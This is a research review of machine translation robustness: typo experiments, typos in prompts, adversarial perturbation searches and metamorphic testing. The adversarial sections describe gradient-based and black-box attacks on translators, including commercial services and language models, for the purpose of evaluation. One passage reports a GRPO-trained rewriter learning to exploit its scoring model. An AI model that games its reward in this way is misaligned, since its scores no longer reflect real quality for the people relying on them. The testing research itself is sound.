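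Peters and Martins also measured how natural the French–English translations looked as the number of swaps grew. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how probable each translation was as English text. The output of both NLLB and GPT-3.5 stayed fluent even at high noise levels. GPT-3.5 lost little translation quality, but NLLB's quality fell much more, with a slope of −20.8 for French–English. NLLB's mistranslations of very noisy text are therefore likely to be fluent, and a reader who doesn't know French can't easily spot them.

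### Do size, languages or tokenizers explain the difference?

NLLB and Tower are at least 14 times as large as the OPUS models and cover many languages, so either property could explain their lead. To check, Peters and Martins repeated the English–French swap experiment with three more models. The 1.2-billion-parameter version of M2M-100, a multilingual system older than NLLB, degraded nearly as much as OPUS. The 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB model is also multilingual and about the same size, but its curve was close to that of the 3.3-billion-parameter model.

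A model can be multilingual and five times as large as OPUS and still be almost as brittle, so these two properties aren't enough to make a model robust. Size may matter within a family, since an NLLB model with 600 million parameters did worse than larger NLLB models. But its developers also made it differently, by distilling it from a model with 54 billion parameters. M2M-100 and NLLB differ in several ways, including their training data and vocabularies. The experiment doesn't show which difference matters, and Peters and Martins leave the question open.

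They also measured how much typos change the output of each system's tokenizer. The overlap in the table is an F1 score, which is 100 if the clean and the noisy text produce the same tokens.

| System | Tokens per English word, clean | Tokens per English word, wrong key | Korean token overlap, swapped letters | Korean–English slope, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.25 | 2.71 | 21.6 | −50.0 |
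| NLLB | 1.40 | 2.20 | 27.6 | −22.9 |
| Tower | 1.42 | 2.47 | 50.0 | −26.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.24 | 2.23 | 39.5 | −20.9 |

OPUS's tokenizer is the most easily disturbed, which may partly explain its poor results. This also slows translation, because the model has to process more than twice as many tokens. But tokenization doesn't explain the order of the other three models. Tower and GPT-3.5 cut Korean into very small pieces, about six per word for Tower and four for GPT-3.5 even without typos, so a swap leaves more of the pieces intact. Tower has the highest overlap, yet it lost more than NLLB, whose overlap is little more than half as high. In English, NLLB and GPT-3.5 produce almost the same number of tokens per word when the text contains wrong keys, yet NLLB's English–French slope for these typos is three times as steep.

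### Does the advantage hold for social media posts?

A model that copes with one swap in every word might still fail on slang. Peters and Martins therefore ran the same systems on the Reddit comments of MTNT. The COMET scores were:

| System | English–French | French–English |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.5 | 80.1 |
| OPUS, further trained on MTNT | 79.4 | 81.7 |
| NLLB | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| NLLB, further trained on MTNT | 80.9 | 82.6 |
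| Tower | 80.7 | 82.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 84.7 |

The gap between OPUS and GPT-3.5 is wider here than on FLORES, growing from 1.1 to 3.8 points for English–French and from 0.2 to 4.7 for French–English. Some of this increase must be due to noise, but probably not all of it. With 2.18% of the English words misspelled, the slopes for the four kinds of typo predict that the English–French gap would widen by 1.0 to 1.5 points, but it widened by 2.7. The slopes may underestimate OPUS's losses at such low rates. A model trained on a large part of the web also handles the slang and subjects of Reddit comments better, however they are spelled. Training OPUS on a small amount of Reddit text recovered about half of the missing points in English–French, which fits that explanation too.

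Because MTNT has no corrected sentences, the team turned to MultiLexNorm, a collection of social media posts, mostly from Twitter, with manual corrections. They used 1,967 English, 583 German and 531 Spanish posts, in which 7% to 9% of the words are non-standard. The loss in estimated quality (ΔQE) was:

| Direction | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
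| English–Spanish | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| German–English | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Spanish–English | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The systems rank in the same order every time. This is the best evidence that the newer ones handle real noise better, because each post serves as its own comparison, which largely cancels out differences in subject matter. However, NLLB beat Tower on faux-BLEU in three of the four translation directions.

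The differences are smaller than with artificial typos, however. In English–German, OPUS lost about 6 times as much as GPT-3.5 on the posts, but between 9 and 49 times as much on the four kinds of typo. These ratios come from different scorers, so they are only roughly comparable. Social media posts contain abbreviations and slang as well as typos, and a model can't work out what an unfamiliar abbreviation means from its letters alone. Some of GPT-3.5's remaining loss may occur only because COMETKiwi gives standard language higher scores.

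### Is it still worth correcting the spelling first?

Belinkov and Bisk had found that spell checking gave mixed results. Peters and Martins tried two correctors on English input. JamSpell is a fast conventional spell checker that uses three-word sequences and processes more than 10,000 words per second on a laptop. They also trained mT5-Large, a neural model with 1.2 billion parameters, to correct misspelled sentences. It is much slower than JamSpell and sometimes generates text with no basis in the input.

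Correcting artificial typos helped most when the translation system handled them poorly. With at least half of the words misspelled, correction with mT5 raised OPUS's English–French score by more than 40 COMET points. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction. When every word contained a character swap, the correctors only partly restored the original sentences, with chrF scores of 85.8 for mT5 and 75.5 for JamSpell. A wrong correction can replace a misspelling that GPT-3.5 would have translated correctly with a real word that means something else.

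Correcting text that had no typos was almost harmless. JamSpell never cost more than half a COMET point, and mT5 never more than 0.11. But both correctors lowered the scores on MTNT, by at least one point for every system:

| English–French, MTNT | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 77.5 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| JamSpell | 76.4 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| mT5-Large | 76.4 | 77.9 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
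| Best of the three for each sentence | 78.7 | 80.1 | 81.6 | 82.2 |

Correcting the input with mT5 improved 29% of Tower's translations and made 35% worse, while JamSpell improved 9% and made 24% worse. Neither corrector was trained on Reddit text. The input has about one misspelling in 50 words, so the correctors had few errors to fix and many chances to damage names, slang and other correct words.

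The last row of the table shows the average score if someone could compare the three translations with the human reference and pick the best one. Taking the best of three scores would raise the average even if the corrections had only random effects, so this row doesn't show that a better corrector would gain a full point.

### What about the models of 2025 and 2026?

The systems in this comparison date from 2020 to early 2024, and most were already old when Peters and Martins presented the work at the ACL conference in July 2025. No one seems to have published a comparable experiment on the strongest language models of 2026, with the same sentences translated at several controlled levels of noise. It would be surprising if these models were more sensitive to typos than GPT-3.5.

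Smaller open models from around 2025 have had such a test. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, examined 18 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. Their program MulTypo imitates the way people mistype on a physical keyboard in 12 languages:

1. Multiply the number of words by the chosen typo rate to get the number of typos.
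2. Pick a word, favouring long ones, and skip numbers.
3. Pick a position in the word, never the first letter and more often a late one.
4. Replace the letter with a neighbouring key, drop it, add a letter after it, or swap two letters that different hands type.

People found MulTypo's errors more natural than random letter errors in every language tested except Arabic. For English, they judged 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with about 5 of 15 sentences with random errors.

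The models then did five tasks, including translation of FLORES sentences into and out of English. The typos were in the text to be translated and in the sources of three worked examples before it, but not in the instruction. Zhao and colleagues compared three sources of typos for one model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, on English, German, French and Hindi. Its translation scores were:

| Typo rate | MulTypo | Random letter errors | Errors from Wikipedia edits |
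|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.35 | 35.47 | 35.20 |
| 40% | 31.39 | 30.16 | 28.12 |
| 70% | 29.68 | 24.21 | 22.47 |

At a typo rate of 10%, already well above what most people produce, the source of the typos made no difference. At 70%, MulTypo's typos did the least damage, and errors that Wikipedia editors had corrected did the most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because their training data contains similar ones, but that doesn't explain the Wikipedia result, since those errors are real too. They probably did more damage because the Wikipedia list also includes words replaced by others with a different meaning. A model that translates the new word faithfully scores lower against the old reference, so part of this loss is due to a flaw in the test.

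Typos did less harm in translation from English than into English in all three model families, and the gap was widest with languages such as Armenian and Georgian. This suggests that a language model recognises misspelled words best in the languages most common in its training data, which is consistent with GPT-3.5's difficulty with Korean. With OPUS, however, typos reduced quality more steeply for English input in all 16 comparisons, so the effect is not a general property of translation. Small models also translate poorly into Armenian even without typos, which may contribute to the gap because their scores have less room to fall.

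The results on model size and individual languages are averages over all five tasks, including mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so they are weak evidence about translation alone. At a typo rate of 10%, Gemma's relative loss fell from 9.9% for the smallest model to 5.7% and 3.7% for the larger ones. OLMo's loss also fell, from 9.5% to about 4%. Qwen shows no such trend, with losses of 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%. Training models to follow instructions improved their scores but didn't make them less sensitive.

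Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are more robust in English and other well-represented languages in the Latin script. The losses in Bengali, 10.6% for Gemma and 17.5% for Qwen, support this. But Qwen lost more in English (5.6%) than in Russian (4.7%), German (4.0%) or French (3.3%). The languages were also not all tested on the same tasks. Gemma lost nothing in Greek, but the Greek tests had no mathematics problems, the task that typos affected most.

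Zhao and colleagues' finding that "typos consistently degrade performance" does not contradict what Peters and Martins found. Zhao and colleagues compared each model's score on noisy text with its own score on clean text and included no older system. Their models can lose points to typos and still be far more robust than OPUS.

### Typos in the instruction

A language model also receives an instruction, and users misspell that too. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction but not the source text. They took four prompts from systems in WMT's 2024 contest and gave them to six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a version of TowerInstruct. Each model translated 500 passages for each language pair (Czech–Ukrainian, English–German and English–Chinese). They never changed the names of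 the two languages in the instruction.

For each kind of error, the team calculated the correlation between translation quality and the prompt's similarity to the original. A value near 1 means quality fell steadily as the prompt became less similar to the original, and a value near 0 means there was no such relation.

| Change to the instruction | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random character errors | "Reaajaky fgo trormm English" | 0.77 |
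| Spelling by ear | "Tranzlate thees from English" | 0.75 |
| Common misspellings and typos | "Trranslate ti from English" | 0.49 |
| Informal wording | "German version of this pls" | 0.44 |
| Simple phrasing by learners | "Make this text in German" | 0.18 |

Spelling errors therefore lowered quality more consistently than clumsy phrasing did, though the correlations in the table don't show how far it fell. The averages also hide large differences between prompts. Common misspellings had a correlation of 0.71 for a prompt with separate headings for the instruction, the input and the response, but −0.01 for a short one that began "Translate this from". With another short prompt, learners' phrasing tended to improve the translations (−0.67).

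The choice of prompt mattered more than most of the realistic errors. Some error-free prompts did worse than others that contained a few errors, and no prompt was best for every model. GPT-4o-mini did well with the headings, but the other models tended to copy parts of them into their answers. The prompt that worked best for EuroLLM and Qwen2.5 made Gemini answer in the wrong language more often.

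When Schmidtová and colleagues read a sample of the outputs, they found that the translations had changed little. Most of the lower scores came from extra text that COMET counts as part of the translation, such as "here is your translation", a repetition of the source or a corrected version of the prompt. For GPT-4o-mini, however, lower scores more often reflected worse translations. Models could produce a valid translation even when a person could not read the instruction, although Llama 3.1 once treated the garbled words as a cipher and tried to decode them.

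This explains how a model can be robust to typos in the source and still score lower when the instruction contains them. A typo in the source can hide information that appears nowhere else. If "doctro" is the only mention of the doctor, the model has to recognise it or get the sentence wrong. An instruction is largely redundant, since two language names and a sentence are usually enough to show what the user wants. Misspelling it has little effect on how well the model understands the sentence, but it can change what the model writes besides the translation. An extra line of text is a small nuisance to a person reading the answer, but a serious error if a program passes the output on to customers.

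The distinction matters less to someone typing into a chat window, because they may misspell words in both parts. None of these three studies tested errors in both parts at once.

Some translation systems also use material that a program has looked up because it seems relevant to the source. *Exposing the Cracks* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when this material is wrong. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were no better at correcting the errors and were even more easily misled, because they tended to justify the wrong material. The models' confidence rose while their accuracy fell. This is a reason not to assume that a model with stronger reasoning is less sensitive to every kind of noise, although false information is a different problem from a misspelled word.

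## What do deliberately searched-for perturbations show about translation?

"The doctor called last week" has 23 letters, and replacing any one of them with another letter of the alphabet gives 575 altered sentences. Suppose a system translates 574 of them well and one badly. A user who mistypes one letter at random then has a 0.17% chance of getting the bad translation, but someone who checks all 575 is certain to find it. If A is the set of allowed edits and loss(e) is the drop in translation quality after edit e, then

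average loss = sum of loss(e) over all edits in A / number of edits in A

worst-case loss = largest loss(e) in A

The average drop in quality estimates how much ordinary users lose, as long as the edits resemble their real errors. The worst case matters to someone who has to rule out a particular failure or expects a deliberate attack. Peters and Martins measured averages, as did Zhao and colleagues, so their results don't show whether a search could still find a typo that ruins a given sentence.

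A search for the worst translation also tends to find edits that change the meaning. One of the 575 sentences is "The doctor culled last week". A system that translates "culled" correctly gets a low score against a reference for "called", so the edit looks like a successful attack.

### How a search finds damaging edits

*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) begins with a 2017 case in which Facebook's system translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. The system had confused the word with another that differs by one character. Nobody had attacked the system. An average score over thousands of sentences can easily hide a failure like this.

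Trying every possible edit is expensive. With a vocabulary of 40,000 words, a ten-word sentence allows about 400,000 replacements of a single word, and the system would have to process each one. A white-box search can estimate all their effects from one pass through the network and back. It first defines an adversarial loss, a number that rises as the correct translation becomes less probable. It then computes the gradient gᵢ, which gives the direction in which a small shift of word i's vector would raise that loss fastest. If wᵢ is the vector of the original word and v the vector of a candidate, the estimated effect of the replacement is

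estimated increase in loss = (v − wᵢ) · gᵢ

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. With wᵢ = (1, 0) and gᵢ = (−2, 1), a candidate at (0, 1) gets (−1)(−2) + (1)(1) = 3, and one at (1, 0.5) gets only 0.5, so the search prefers the first. The estimate is reliable only for small shifts, and swapping one word for another can be a large one. Ebrahimi and colleagues applied the same idea to single characters and found a correlation of 0.61 between estimated and true increases, which is good enough for ranking candidates.

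When every word contained an error, random noise was already close to the worst case for a system like theirs, and their search gained little over it. Their French–English system scored about 37 BLEU on clean text. After one letter was inserted into each word, it scored 4.7 if the search had chosen the letters and 4.9 if they were random, so either method destroyed the translation. For swapped letters in German, random edits did slightly more damage than searched ones.

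Searching helped when the goal was to remove one chosen word from the translation. In French, this took an average of 1.9 character changes with gradients and 7.7 without. In a harder version, the attacker also chooses the replacement word. Changing "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" made the German–English system call a man a "psychopath" instead of a therapist. Seq2Sick, an attack published by Cheng and colleagues the same year, is also designed to force chosen keywords into the output.

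### What should count as a successful attack?

Researchers judged these early attacks mainly by how they changed the translation. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) argues that an adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the source as well as destroy the meaning of the translation. If an edit turns "he's very friendly" into "he's very adversarial", the system should produce a different translation.

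They turn the criterion into numbers in three steps:

1. Measure the similarity between the original and the edited source, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Score both translations against the human reference and compute the relative loss, (score before − score after) / score before. If the score has risen, the loss is 0.
3. Add the two numbers.

success = source similarity + relative loss in target score

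An attack succeeds if source similarity and relative loss add up to more than 1. The relative loss then exceeds 1 − source similarity, so the edit has harmed the translation more than the source. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both values and using their sum only when a single number is necessary.

They then attacked systems that translate French, German and Czech talks into English, replacing up to three words per sentence. The first search could choose any word in the vocabulary. The second could choose only among the ten words whose vectors were closest to the original word's, in the hope that their meanings would be related. The third swapped letters inside a word to produce one unknown to the system, or repeated the last letter if that failed. For "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the first search replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" (building), the second with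 "interrogez" (interrogate) and the third with "Puorquoi".

With chrF as the measure on both sides, the results for a French–English Transformer with a whole-word vocabulary were:

| Allowed replacement | Source similarity | Loss in translation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.732 | 0.247 | 0.979 |
| One of the ten nearest words | 0.779 | 0.186 | 0.965 |
| Swapped letters | 0.870 | 0.218 | 1.088 |

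The unconstrained search damages the translation most, so by the older standard it would be the best attack. But it lowers the source similarity by 27% and the translation score by 25%, so it harms the source more than the translation. Letter swaps lower the source similarity by 13% and the translation score by 22%. Their success was above 1 in all 12 combinations of language, architecture and vocabulary, ranging from 1.03 to 1.10. The nearest-word attack never reached 1, and the unconstrained search did so only once, with 1.005.

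A system with a whole-word vocabulary is easy to attack with letter swaps because it gives every unknown word the same vector. When the French–English Transformer used subwords, its loss fell from 0.218 to 0.179, but the attack still had a success of 1.06.

### How far can the success score be trusted?

The sum depends on whether chrF is a fair measure of meaning. Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of original and edited French sentences, and 1,200 pairs of English sentences in which one was the reference and the other a system's translation. The scale ran from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (same meaning and well-formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed. The correlations with the automatic scores were:

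| Sentences | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French sources | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

METEOR is an older score that gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems. chrF had the highest correlation of the three scores in both languages, though in English its lead over METEOR could be due to chance. Even so, a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 leaves plenty of room for error on a single sentence.

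chrF may favour letter swaps, because "Puorquoi" shares some character sequences with "Pourquoi", while a perfect synonym may share none. When the team used METEOR instead, the nearest-word edits scored closer to the original than the letter swaps did in Czech and German, but not in French. So part of the letter swaps' advantage comes from the choice of score. The human ratings still suggest that many of the word replacements changed the meaning. Of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF above 78, whereas the unconstrained edits averaged only 73.

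The score can also understate real damage. Michel and colleagues give "C'était en Juillet 1969" as an example of a failed attack. The system first translated it as "This was in July 1969". After two letter swaps in the source, it produced "This is. in 1969", which omits the month. The measured loss is still 0, apparently because the reference reads "This is from July, 1969" and the new output matches its first two words. The source similarity is only 0.54 because two swaps disturb a large share of such a short sentence, although a French reader would understand "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". Both values are too low, which makes the attack look weaker than it was.

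Such errors matter less in averages over thousands of sentences, where the advantage of letter swaps over free word replacement is fairly convincing, but a sum of 1.05 for a single edit is very weak evidence.

### Attacks on commercial translators

Other attacks also searched for edits that preserve meaning. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to find edits that keep the meaning but lower a score such as BLEU. *TransFool* (2023) uses gradients to search for edits and a language model to keep the edited sentence fluent and close to the original. Its edits also worked on systems whose weights the search had not used, and even changing a name could make a translation worse. The new name should appear in the translation, so only damage to the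 rest of the sentence counts as a fault.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, attacked Google Translate, Alibaba's translator and Baidu Translate, where an outsider sees only the output. Their method was designed for classifiers. It sends a small set of texts to the system, groups them by the content of text and output, and trains a substitute classifier to predict the group. The search then replaces words with synonyms to change the substitute's prediction, so it needs the real system only to test the finished sentences. The results for English input were:

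| System and target language | Loss in BLEU, one attempt | Loss in BLEU, five attempts | Source similarity, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, French | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.871 |
| Alibaba, French | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.878 |
| Baidu, French | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.876 |
| Google, Chinese | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.863 |
| Alibaba, Chinese | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.863 |
| Baidu, Chinese | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.870 |

All of these pass the threshold of 1, with sums between 1.14 and 1.50 for five attempts. But similarity is now the cosine between two sentence vectors from a neural network instead of chrF. This cosine is often well above 0 even for sentences with little in common, so adding it to the relative loss in BLEU makes the threshold much easier to pass, and the threshold loses its original meaning.

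A synonym in the source can also lead to a different but correct translation, which BLEU penalises. The losses in the table include an unknown number of such cases. They show that an outsider can change commercial translations a lot with very few attempts, but they aren't good estimates of how much worse the translations became. Synonym attacks on sentiment classifiers have a similar problem.

### Rewriting the whole sentence

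Recent searches rewrite most of the sentence to create harder tests. Developers want these because current systems make so few errors on ordinary test sentences that the tests barely distinguish between the systems. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) contrast this aim with that of adversarial examples, which are otherwise easy-to-translate sentences with small changes.

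Their method, MT-breaker, imitates how experts look for weaknesses. The translation system translates a text, and a language model reads the translation and rewrites the text to make it harder. After ten rounds, the method selects the version whose translation has the worst quality-estimation score. The team started from 100 English texts and translated into five languages. Google Translate's average score fell from 85.6 to 67.0 out of 100 on texts tailored to it. On the same texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell only from 89.2 to 82.2.

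A test set built this way is unfair to the system the search targeted. Zouhar and colleagues therefore suggest searching separately against each system and comparing how much each one's performance drops in the worst case.

The rewrites often change the meaning of the sentence. For example, "Going back up tomorrow and we're doing stalls and slow flight" became "Going back up tomorrow; we're doing stalls and spins, and then some unusual attitudes". The pilot now has a different training plan, and an unprepared translator could easily mistranslate "unusual attitudes", an aviation term for dangerous positions of the aircraft.

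To find out whether the texts were hard only for machines, the team had professionals produce Czech and German translations of those tailored to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The professionals also did worse on the rewrites than on the originals, on all four reported scores. On the score where Gemini fell most, from 91.8 to 73.9, the human translations fell from 87.2 to 77.7. Subtracting the human loss from Gemini's 18-point loss leaves about 8 points on that score, and between 0.5 and 2.4 points on the other three. Most of the difficulty that the search found therefore seems to be general rather than specific to Gemini.

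### Does the search beat random replacement?

Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, returned to gradient-based search. Their search lowers the score given by Sentinel, a neural network that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. In the stronger of two versions, the first phase replaces tokens to make the text harder to translate, which produces nonsense such as "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya". The second phase replaces tokens to make the text fluent again.

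The example they trace from start to finish begins as "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" and ends as "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". The study group and its report are both gone, so a correct translation should change too.

The search lowered the average xCOMET score from 0.93 to 0.82 across 200 texts, five languages and three systems, including Gemini 3 Flash. Replacing random words with common ones lowered it more than the search did in all 25 combinations of language and system in the detailed results, but the search produces more fluent text.

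Human raters found the perturbed sentences less fluent than the scores from the language model that guided the second phase suggested. On a scale from 1 to 5, grammaticality fell from 4.0 to 2.4 and plausibility from 4.4 to 2.8, while translation quality fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, a difference within the margin of error. A milder version replaced one to three words and produced sentences such as "it was my cable to assist you today", presumably from "my pleasure". NLLB translated "cable" into Czech as "telegram". The correct translation is unclear, since a human translator might keep "cable" or assume it was a mistake and restore "pleasure".

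### Fewer grammatical errors, but the same meaning?

In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) made the most careful attempt to keep the English intact. They trained a language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to directly write a version of each text that is difficult to translate. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several versions of each text and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. The score rewards difficulty of translation, correct grammar, similar length to the original and, to a limited extent, similar meaning.

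When the trained model rewrote texts from WMT's 2025 contest, the average COMETKiwi score for translations into Italian by NLLB and OPUS fell from 0.63 to 0.48. An automatic grammar checker found 1.36 errors per text in the rewrites, compared with 3.45 in the originals, so bad grammar does not explain why the rewrites are harder to translate. The same model without the additional training also corrected the grammar, but translations of its rewrites scored 0.64. The additional training used the 2025 texts, but the fall was even larger on unseen texts from 2024, from 0.74 to 0.54.

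COMETKiwi scores were used both to train the model and to measure its success, so the model could have learned to exploit the scorer. It did something similar when trained for too long, responding to a sentence about Guinness with "High-five" seven times. The team chose an earlier version of the model by hand. COMETKiwi also tends to score standard language higher, which may also have lowered the scores, since many of the rewrites are slangy.

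The human evaluation answers part of this objection. Ten native speakers of German rated 50 English texts in three versions, each with a German translation by NLLB. German had played no role in the training. The average ratings from 1 to 100 were:

| English text | Grammaticality | Naturalness | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.8 | 67.1 | 56.5 |
| Rewritten by the untrained model | 74.8 | 64.4 | 57.6 |
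| Rewritten by the trained model | 67.1 | 60.0 | 41.3 |

The translations really were worse, with ratings 15 points lower. People found the trained model's English slightly less grammatical than the originals, despite its lower error count, and 7 points less natural. Zogaj and colleagues argue that the less fluent English can't explain the whole drop in translation quality, because the trained model's less fluent rewrites did not have clearly worse translations than its more fluent ones. A sample of only 50 texts could miss a weak relation, but the argument seems right because the translation ratings fell about twice as much as the naturalness ratings.

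The raters did not judge whether a rewrite kept the original's meaning, and the training did little to ensure that it did. A rewrite earns five times the drop it causes in the COMETKiwi score, up to 2 points. If the cosine similarity between its sentence vector and the original's is below 0.70, it gets 0.8 points less than a rewrite above that threshold. A further drop of 0.16 in COMETKiwi is enough to offset this. The team had tried a reward that kept rising with similarity, but the model then made only minimal edits.

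In one example, the original describes Meghan's new brand as "another valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people", and the rewrite describes it as "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk". The rewrite changes the meaning from selling luxury to ordinary people to mixing with them, so a faithful translation has to change too.

Other rewrites keep the meaning. For example, "This will be the year that Guinness loses its cool. Cheers to that!" became "This'll be the year Guinness gets its mojo whacked. Raise a glass to that!" A good translator should translate both well, so the pair is a fair test of sensitivity to wording, although the translations needn't be identical. After the rewrite, NLLB's score fell from 0.67 to 0.40, but OPUS's rose from 0.47 to 0.59.

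## How can errors be found without reference translations or labels?

There are usually no reference translations for this morning's news or sentiment labels for this week's reviews. Metamorphic testing needs neither, because it compares a system's outputs for related inputs. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to determine. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) gives the example of a program that squares numbers. A tester may not know the square of 738.62, but −738.62 must have the same square, so if the program gives different results for the two numbers, at least one result is wrong.

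### From squares to sentences

The rule about squares is a metamorphic relation. It consists of a condition on the inputs, Rᵢ, and a condition on the outputs, Rₒ. If f is the system, x₁ the original input and x₂ the changed one, then

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

which means that the outputs should meet their condition whenever the inputs meet theirs.

In a translation example, x₁ is "The doctor called last week" and x₂ is "The doctor called last month". Rᵢ holds if the two sentences differ in meaning, and Rₒ holds if their translations differ. A system that writes "letzte Woche" ("last week") in both German translations violates the relation.

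For sentiment analysis, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". The input relation Rᵢ is that a synonym replaces one word without changing the sentiment, and the output relation Rₒ is that the label stays the same. If a classifier labels the first sentence "positive" and the second "neutral", at least one label must be wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which. Two matching labels can still both be wrong, so, like a high CONSIS score, they don't show that the classifier is correct.

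Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of a correct system, so any violation indicates a fault. This definition works for squaring a number, but most rules about language have exceptions. For example, changing "good" to "excellent" shouldn't change a positive label, but it may well raise a star rating. Someone therefore has to read the outputs to confirm that a violation is a real error. The method's precision is the share of reported violations that contain a real error.

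### Does the grammar of the translation stay the same?

Pesu and colleagues published the first metamorphic test of machine translation, according to *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024). Another early test, by Zhou and Sun, changed names in simple sentences such as "Tom likes Nike". He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, wanted a test for ordinary news sentences. They assumed that replacing one word should rarely change the grammatical structure of the translation:

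1. Hide one noun or adjective and let BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, suggest replacements of the same part of speech.
2. Translate the original sentence and all the variants.
3. Run a parser on each translation to get its parse tree, which records how the words depend on each other (for example, which noun is the subject of which verb).
4. Compare the trees, and report the variants whose trees differ most from the original's if the distance exceeds a threshold.

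If aₖ and bₖ are the numbers of times that relation type k occurs in the two translations, then

distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + …

Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, and did so again when "cute" replaced "smart". When "tall" replaced it, the Chinese sentence meant "I live on campus, I am tall". The error can be detected because this translation has a different structure from the other two. Comparing parse trees also avoids some false alarms that comparing characters would cause. For example, "On Friday, we went to the movies" and "We went to the movies on Friday" differ in many character positions but contain the same grammatical relations.

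In 2019, the team tested Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator by translating 200 English sentences from CNN into Chinese. For Google, 64 of 92 reports (69.5%) contained a real error, and for Bing, 70 of 100 did. Comparing the raw text instead of the trees gave a precision of 55% for Google and 59% for Bing. A higher threshold raised precision to about 86% but produced fewer reports.

Some false alarms came from BERT, which could turn "on the way" into "on the fact". Others came from parser errors or from correct translations with different structures, like "10 years from now" and "after 10 years".

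### Does the translation react to a change in meaning?

A system that ignores the replaced word passes the structure test, since identical translations have identical trees. *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance*, by Gupta, He and colleagues (2020), introduced a test for this failure. Their program changes the meaning of a sentence and reports a suspected error if the translation stays exactly the same. It either deletes a word or phrase, or replaces a word with one predicted by BERT. For replacements, it uses thesauruses to discard synonyms and a parser to discard variants with a different structure.

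One of the CNN sentences begins "The South has emerged as a hub of new auto manufacturing". After the program changed "emerged" to "died", the Chinese translation still meant that the South had become a hub.

Gupta and colleagues translated the same 200 sentences into Chinese and Hindi, and found 308 wrong translations by Google and 223 by Bing. Of the 799 reports based on replaced words, 452 contained a real error, a precision of 57%. Precision differed widely between the systems. For translation into Hindi, 64% of the reports on Google contained a real error, but only 3 of the 27 on Bing did. A stricter filter for similar meanings could raise the precision to 100%, but it left only 28 reports.

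Many false alarms occurred because the changed sentence made little sense. When the program deleted "months" from "Three months later", the Chinese translation still contained "three months later". Gupta and colleagues didn't count this as an error, because the system had filled in the missing word. But "has died as a hub" is strange English too, so a system might also treat "died" as a mistake. Models trained to correct wrong words, like those of Issam and colleagues, would probably trigger more of these reports.

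### Does the rest of the sentence stay the same?

*Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents TransRepair, a program that replaces a noun, adjective or number with a word that occurs in similar contexts, such as "boys" with "girls". The rest of the translation should stay the same. In July 2019, Google Translate translated "Men do good research in computer science" into Chinese meaning that men do "very good" research. When the sentence was about women, the Chinese meant that they did "a lot" of research.

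The program doesn't know which words of the translation correspond to the replaced word. It therefore finds the stretches where the two translations differ, tries deleting up to one from each and keeps the highest similarity. One of its four similarity measures is

similarity = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer text

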